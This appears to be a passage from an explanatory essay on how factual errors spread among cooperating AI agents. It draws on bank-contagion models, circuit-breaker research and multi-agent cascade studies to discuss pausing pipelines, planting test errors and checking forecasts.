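The proposal hasn't been tested experimentally, and the evidence from stock markets is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) argue that investors who fear a halt sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. As their model predicted, US futures prices became more volatile as the market fell toward the limit, although the bad news behind the fall could also have contributed.

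China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China set its limit at a 5% fall, the market hit it on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished the rule. But WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders held back before the four US halts of March 2020 and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Its members run such halts, so it isn't a neutral source. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found calmer trading as prices neared a limit, but it studied daily limits on price changes, not market-wide halts.

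Whether a trading halt helps may depend on what caused prices to fall. In a simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), halts reduced a fall caused by mistaken orders. An AI agent's false output is more like a mistaken order than like real bad news. When the bad news is real, a halt only delays trades that investors have good reasons to make.

The magnet effect seems unlikely for most factual errors, because a researcher agent loses nothing if it has the wrong number when a pause begins. It could occur if agents have deadlines and rush out unchecked work before a pause, or if they hold deposits and withdraw them before a freeze. An engineer could test for it by telling only some of the agents that a pause is close.

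A bigger difficulty is knowing when to pause. Everyone can see a share price fall, but a wrong number can spread through a pipeline without any increase in messages or spending, so the triggers that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would miss the bus error. Vereckey reports that Chen advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market isn't working instead of relying on price alone. For agents, such a sign might be a failed spot check or a disagreement between two researchers about the same number.

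A pause keeps an error from reaching more agents, but someone still has to find and correct it before the agents resume. Investors can use a trading halt to gather information and reconsider, whereas paused agents do nothing and resume with the same notes.

### When the city finds the mistake

Once someone has found an error, agents can be easier to rescue than banks. After B defaults, someone has to bear the loss of 10, whether A's shareholders, D or the taxpayer. If the city finds the wrong count before acting on the report, nobody has to pay for the extra chargers. Replacing the editor with a fresh copy also doesn't frighten depositors or break contracts, as closing a bank can.

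The matrix of links shows which work to repeat. If R1 made the error, the city needs to check or rerun four of the eight agents (including R1) in the one-way version, and every agent except the planner in the shared-store version.

The error is harder to find than a failed bank, because the pipeline finishes normally with the wrong answer. Once the city has acted on the error, recovering from it also becomes more like rescuing a bank. If the city has ordered chargers for 2,100 buses and the supplier won't cancel, correcting every agent won't recover the money.

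## Testing the prediction against real cascades

The forecasts for the bus pipeline use methods from models of bank contagion, so it is fair to judge them by those models' record of predicting trouble among banks, which is modest. But researchers can test agents far more thoroughly than banks, and one team has already forecast cascades among 1,000 simulated agents with considerable success.

### How well the models predict bank failures

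When researchers put real loan data into a model that counts only defaults, they typically find little contagion, according to Caccioli. One bank fails, its lenders absorb the loss, and the process stops. The economist Christian Upper reviewed such studies in 2011 and still considered the risk serious. *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks* (Ferracci and Cimini, 2021) summarises his argument that a cascade could hit a substantial part of the banking system, even if it happens rarely.

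Models that include more routes for losses to spread predict larger losses. Battiston and colleagues simulated 183 European banks between 2008 and 2013. In the simulation, the banks' outside investments lost value, then their loans to each other, and then the banks sold assets to restore their leverage. The last two stages did more damage than the original shock. Caccioli concludes from studies of real banking systems that shared assets spread more losses than loans between banks do. The predicted damage therefore depends heavily on which routes a modeller includes, and a simulation alone can't show which choice is right.

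Huang, Vodenska and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Bi-partite Graphs*, compared a model with real bank failures. They took the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks, with assets divided into 13 kinds, and reduced the value of one kind. In the model, any bank whose assets fell far enough below its debts failed. Its failure lowered the price of everything it owned, which could make other banks fail. The researchers compared the result with the 371 banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2011.

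In one setting, where loans for construction and land development lost 40% of their value, the model identified half of the banks that actually failed and wrongly predicted failure for 6% of the others. In another setting, it identified 78% of the failures but gave false alarms for 20% of the other banks. If there were 7,000 banks in total, the first setting would produce about 185 correct warnings and about 400 false alarms, so two in three warnings would be wrong.

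This is much better than guessing, but it isn't quite a forecast, because the researchers tested many settings and several kinds of asset against the same list of failures. The result depended heavily on which asset they chose. When they reduced the value of loans secured by family homes instead of construction loans, the model did hardly better than chance, although many people blamed home loans for the crisis. Someone running the model in 2007 would have had to guess that construction loans would cause the trouble.

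Huang, Vodenska and colleagues also tested whether the cascade improved the predictions. Some banks in the model failed immediately, and others failed only after earlier failures had lowered asset prices. The later failures also matched real ones better than chance. But the banks that failed later probably owned many of the same assets as those that failed first, so a larger initial loss with no cascade might have identified many of them too.

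Ferracci and Cimini's study of loans in an Italian electronic market from 2005 to 2012 helps show how much a forecaster gains from knowing who lent to whom. They compared each year's network with random networks in which every bank kept its total lending, total borrowing and number of partners. The estimated risk to the whole system was usually about the same. In 2009, after Lehman's failure, the real network was safer than the random ones, which fits other evidence that banks had become warier of each other. In 2012, after the European Central Bank had offered banks three-year loans, the real network was riskier. For individual banks, the exact pattern of links often mattered.

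Both sides of that comparison are simulations, and Ferracci and Cimini had to estimate each bank's capital because the data were anonymous. Still, their results suggest that a forecast based on totals can be accurate in calm years but wrong in a crisis, when the links between banks change. Links between agents could change too, for example if agents consult more of the others when a tool fails, and a test under normal conditions would miss that change.

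### Planting an error that leaves a trail

An engineer can run the same pipeline hundreds of times and choose where an error starts, which economists can't do with the 2008 financial crisis. For the bus pipeline, the engineer could use a test copy whose reports go to nobody. The city has 1,200 electric buses, and the engineer changes the number in R1's note to 1,370. At $50,000 per charger, this raises the total from $60 million to $68.5 million. If the final report contains $68.5 million, the engineer can recognise the planted error even though the writer has left out the number of buses.

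A planted total of 1,370 suits this test better than the original mistake of 2,100, because agents are unlikely to reach 1,370 without R1's note. Another agent might misread the same table and arrive at 2,100 independently, and the engineer would wrongly count that as adoption. The number also has to be plausible, since agents may treat a meaningless codeword or an absurd count differently from a believable mistake. Some runs should have no planted error, to show how often the same wrong total appears anyway.

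Searching for matching words or numbers can help trace errors, but only after checking that the matches aren't accidental. The researcher He looked for the web addresses and distinctive title words of search results in the agent's next message or tool call, and found 36% of the results there. Only 0.12% of the same results matched unrelated messages, so few of the original matches were accidental.

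Even a genuine match doesn't prove adoption, because the editor may mention the number without accepting it, as the agents in Rodrigues's experiment did. A more reliable method is to change the planted number and see whether the conclusion changes with it. If R1's note contains 1,430 in a second set of runs, an editor that relies on it will write $71.5 million, while one that only mentions it will still write $60 million.

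### Measuring agents in their real setting

The next step is to measure how often each agent adopts the error. Baumann and Starnini asked their model 200 times about each situation, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough for an agent that adopts an error about half the time. But if an agent adopts it only 1% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 200 attempts will produce no adoptions. A company that runs the pipeline thousands of times a month would need a larger test to measure that risk.

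Testing an agent with a short question can also give a precise but wrong result. The reviewer in the bus pipeline receives a finished summary with a calculation to check, and it may respond differently if someone just asks whether the city has 1,370 electric buses. The engineer should therefore save the full contexts of real runs, insert the planted error where it would naturally appear, and ask the agent to do its normal job.

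Miscounting exposures can distort an estimate more than running too few tests. One analysis used labelled records of multi-agent runs to estimate how often agents understood instructions from other agents. An early version counted one handoff in a typical MetaGPT run, when there were four. Since 63% of those runs showed some misalignment between agents, the wrong count would have implied that agents understood only 37% of instructions. With corrected counts, and an allowance for failures that didn't depend on the number of handoffs, the estimate across all the systems was 94%.

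### Predicting a layout before running it

A model with adjustable values can match past runs without being able to predict new ones. For example, Xie and colleagues' curves closely follow the spread of errors in four network layouts, but the researchers fitted separate values to each layout. Predicting runs randomly set aside from each layout would be a better test, but still an easy one, because the model would have been fitted to other runs from the same layouts. An engineer choosing between layouts needs to test the model's predictions on a layout that wasn't used to fit it.

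Suppose the engineer has tested only the one-way bus pipeline and wants to predict how the shared-store version will behave. In the one-way version, R2 reads only the planner's instructions, so those runs don't show how R2 responds to R1's notes. The engineer can measure this separately by showing R2 one, two or three wrong notes from other agents. The engineer should write down the forecast before anyone runs the complete shared-store pipeline, because it would be tempting to adjust the forecast after seeing the result.

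A known result can influence a model even when no number in the model is fitted to it, as He's work shows. He used separate measurements of how much information agents keep and how many tokens they use to predict what share of coding sessions would benefit from handing work to a second agent. The prediction was between 0.7% and 11.3%, and the actual share was 7.8%. Without token use, the model had predicted 70%. An earlier version of the paper left out token use and worked backwards from observed behaviour, so He knew roughly what the answer should be before adding it. He claims only that the prediction has the right order of magnitude.

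Predictions also tend to be less accurate on data not used to fit the model. According to He, Kim and colleagues' regression explained only about 37% of the variation in team performance when they tested it on such data.

### Comparing the forecast with a simple guess

Suppose planted errors reach the report in 20% of runs. Someone who always predicts that they won't is right 80% of the time, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of skill. A better one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the error reached the report and 0 if it didn't. Always forecasting 20% gives

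0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Lower scores are better, so a contagion model for this pipeline should score below 0.16. In a real test, the simple forecast would use the average from the layouts already tested, because nobody would know the new layout's rate in advance.

The simple guess could assume that the number of agents that adopt an error is proportional to the number it can reach through the links. In the one-way version, R1's error can reach three other agents. If one of them adopts it on average, the simple guess for the shared-store version, where the error can reach six others, is two. If a model with dozens of measured values can't predict the number more accurately than this, measuring them was not worthwhile.

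An average can also hide how much outcomes vary between runs. If an error spreads to no other agents in half the runs and to all six in the rest, the average is three, although no run ends with three. A useful forecast would give the chance of each outcome.

### Repeating the test after a model change

A new model can change the chance that each agent adopts an error, so the old measurements no longer apply. It can also change how often agents go wrong together, which is why Ross and colleagues recommend evaluating whole populations of agents as well as individual models.

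When someone changes a model or rewrites an agent's instructions, the engineer has to rerun some tests with the whole pipeline, because measuring each researcher's error rate separately can't show whether the researchers now more often make the same mistakes as each other.

### Forecasting cascades among 1,000 agents

Baumann and Starnini have come closest to carrying out this procedure. They measured how often mistral:7b shared each political post and used those rates to forecast how far the post would spread among 1,000 agents. They then ran the cascades, querying the model for every decision, and didn't adjust the forecast to fit the results. They ran about 14,100 cascades in total, covering four posts, three kinds of network and up to 12 starting conditions, with 100 runs of each combination.

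A simpler example shows how the forecast works. Suppose every agent in a large random network has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. A share s of the agents start by sharing it. Let q be the chance that a link leads to an agent that has shared. That agent either started the cascade or was persuaded by at least two of its three other contacts, so

q = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³)

One starts with q = 0, calculates the right side, uses the result as the new q, and repeats until q stops changing. If 10% of agents start by sharing the post, q settles at one sixth, and about 22% of agents end up sharing it. If 12% start, q keeps rising until every agent shares the post. The tipping point is one ninth, or about 11.1%.

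Baumann and Starnini replaced the fixed rule of two contacts with the measured chances of sharing, and let agents have different numbers of contacts. In a network with random links, averaging five per agent, the share of agents that had to start with a post for it to reach half the population ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, depending on the post. The forecasts reproduced these differences and the tipping points. The post about defunding the police and one of the posts about migration differed most from the forecasts, spreading slightly earlier than predicted.

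They also tried forecasts that left out part of what they had measured.

| Response used in the forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Measured separately for each number of contacts | Close match in all three kinds of network |
| Averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts | Usually too much spread, but missed one large cascade |
| Measured for an agent with 155 contacts and applied by share | Large cascades from even the smallest starting group |
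| Measured for an agent with 155 contacts and applied by number | Hardly any spread beyond the starting group |

The average gave poor forecasts in a network with a few hubs, with a mean error of 17 to 38 percentage points depending on the post. Most agents had three to five contacts, and only 11% had ten or more. But the average gave every number of contacts equal weight, so these 11% accounted for 94% of it. Agents with many contacts were persuaded by a smaller share of them, so the forecasts overestimated the spread. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts did not remove the error.

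In the sparsest network, the prediction based on the average was instead too low. The post about gun rights spread to about 73% of agents when only 1.6% started by sharing it, because agents with few contacts often shared it after one contact had. The average didn't reflect this. Applying the same correction in every case can't fix both kinds of error, since the direction of the error depends on the post and the network.

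The averaged forecast would have been exactly as good as the detailed one if every agent had had the same number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini checked this by calculating the error for networks where agents had seven contacts on average. The error was zero when every agent had exactly seven, and grew to between 17 and 30 percentage points as the numbers became more unequal. An engineer should therefore test a forecast on a network where some agents have many more contacts than others, because a poor method can look perfect on an evenly connected one.

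Baumann and Starnini describe the success of the detailed forecast as expected. They had used the same prompt to measure how agents responded to everything they saw, so the theory's approximations were almost the only possible source of error. The result is strong evidence that measurements of single agents can predict the behavior of a whole population, provided the measurements include everything the agents respond to. We still don't know whether anyone can measure all of that for working agents.

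Unlike those agents, an editor in a real pipeline remembers earlier drafts, reads arguments and may open the original table. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such features one at a time, for example a persona and then a memory, and measuring how far off the forecast is at each stage. For the bus pipeline, the test could start with an editor that sees only the notes, and later give it the table and its previous reasoning.

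Their equation is poorly suited to eight agents because it assumes a large network with few short loops. But they also made the forecast by simulation, replacing each query to the model with a random draw from the measured response. This works for a pipeline of any size. An engineer could simulate the shared-store version thousands of times with very little computation, then compare the results with perhaps a hundred real runs.

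### What records from deployed agents can add

Records of everyday use complement tests with planted errors by showing which cascades are possible in practice. Of 7,244 sessions of two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, only 563 started a second agent. Those sessions usually started agents one at a time, and none of the added agents started another. An error in such a session can travel only a step or two between agents, so its path probability matters more than any tipping point. Larger teams, like the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, could behave very differently.

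These records show how agents divided their work, not whether they adopted each other's false claims. Records of who commented on whom on Moltbook have a similar limit, because a comment may reject the post it answers. Baumann and Starnini mention cybersecurity incidents caused by swarms of agents as a reason to study collective behaviour. But testing a contagion model with an incident would require a record that traces a claim from one agent's output into another agent's context, and evidence that the second agent relied on it.

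Everyday records can also mislead about causes. When He studied whether coding agents hand over more work as their context fills up, sessions with more tool calls at first seemed to hand over work more often. But the total included calls by the second agent, so handing over work made a session look larger. Counting only the calls before the first handover reversed the result, because sessions that handed over work early now looked small. When He used only data from before each decision, a fuller context made a handover slightly less likely.

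The same mistake is possible in a study of contagion. An agent that has adopted a false claim may write more messages about it, so its total number of messages would seem to predict adoption. Only the messages it received before adopting the claim can help explain why it did.

Studying only known incidents also makes β look too high. Suppose 1,000 notes from researchers each contain an error, and each error has to pass through three agents to reach a report. If ten errors reach a report and the company investigates only those, every agent along the way will have passed the error on, and β will look like 100%. If the three agents are equally likely to pass an error on, the true value is about 22%, because 0.22<sup>3</sup> is roughly 1%, or ten in 1,000. To estimate β, the company also has to find errors that stopped before reaching a report, either by checking a random sample of notes or by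 planting errors itself.

A company can still tell from an incident whether one agent's false statement caused another's, if it saved what each agent had in its context. For example, if the editor wrote a wrong total after reading R1's note, the company could rerun the editor 50 times with the original note and 50 times with the note's number corrected. If the wrong total appears in 40 of the first runs and 2 of the second, the note caused most of the errors. Without the saved context, the company would know only that both agents had been wrong.
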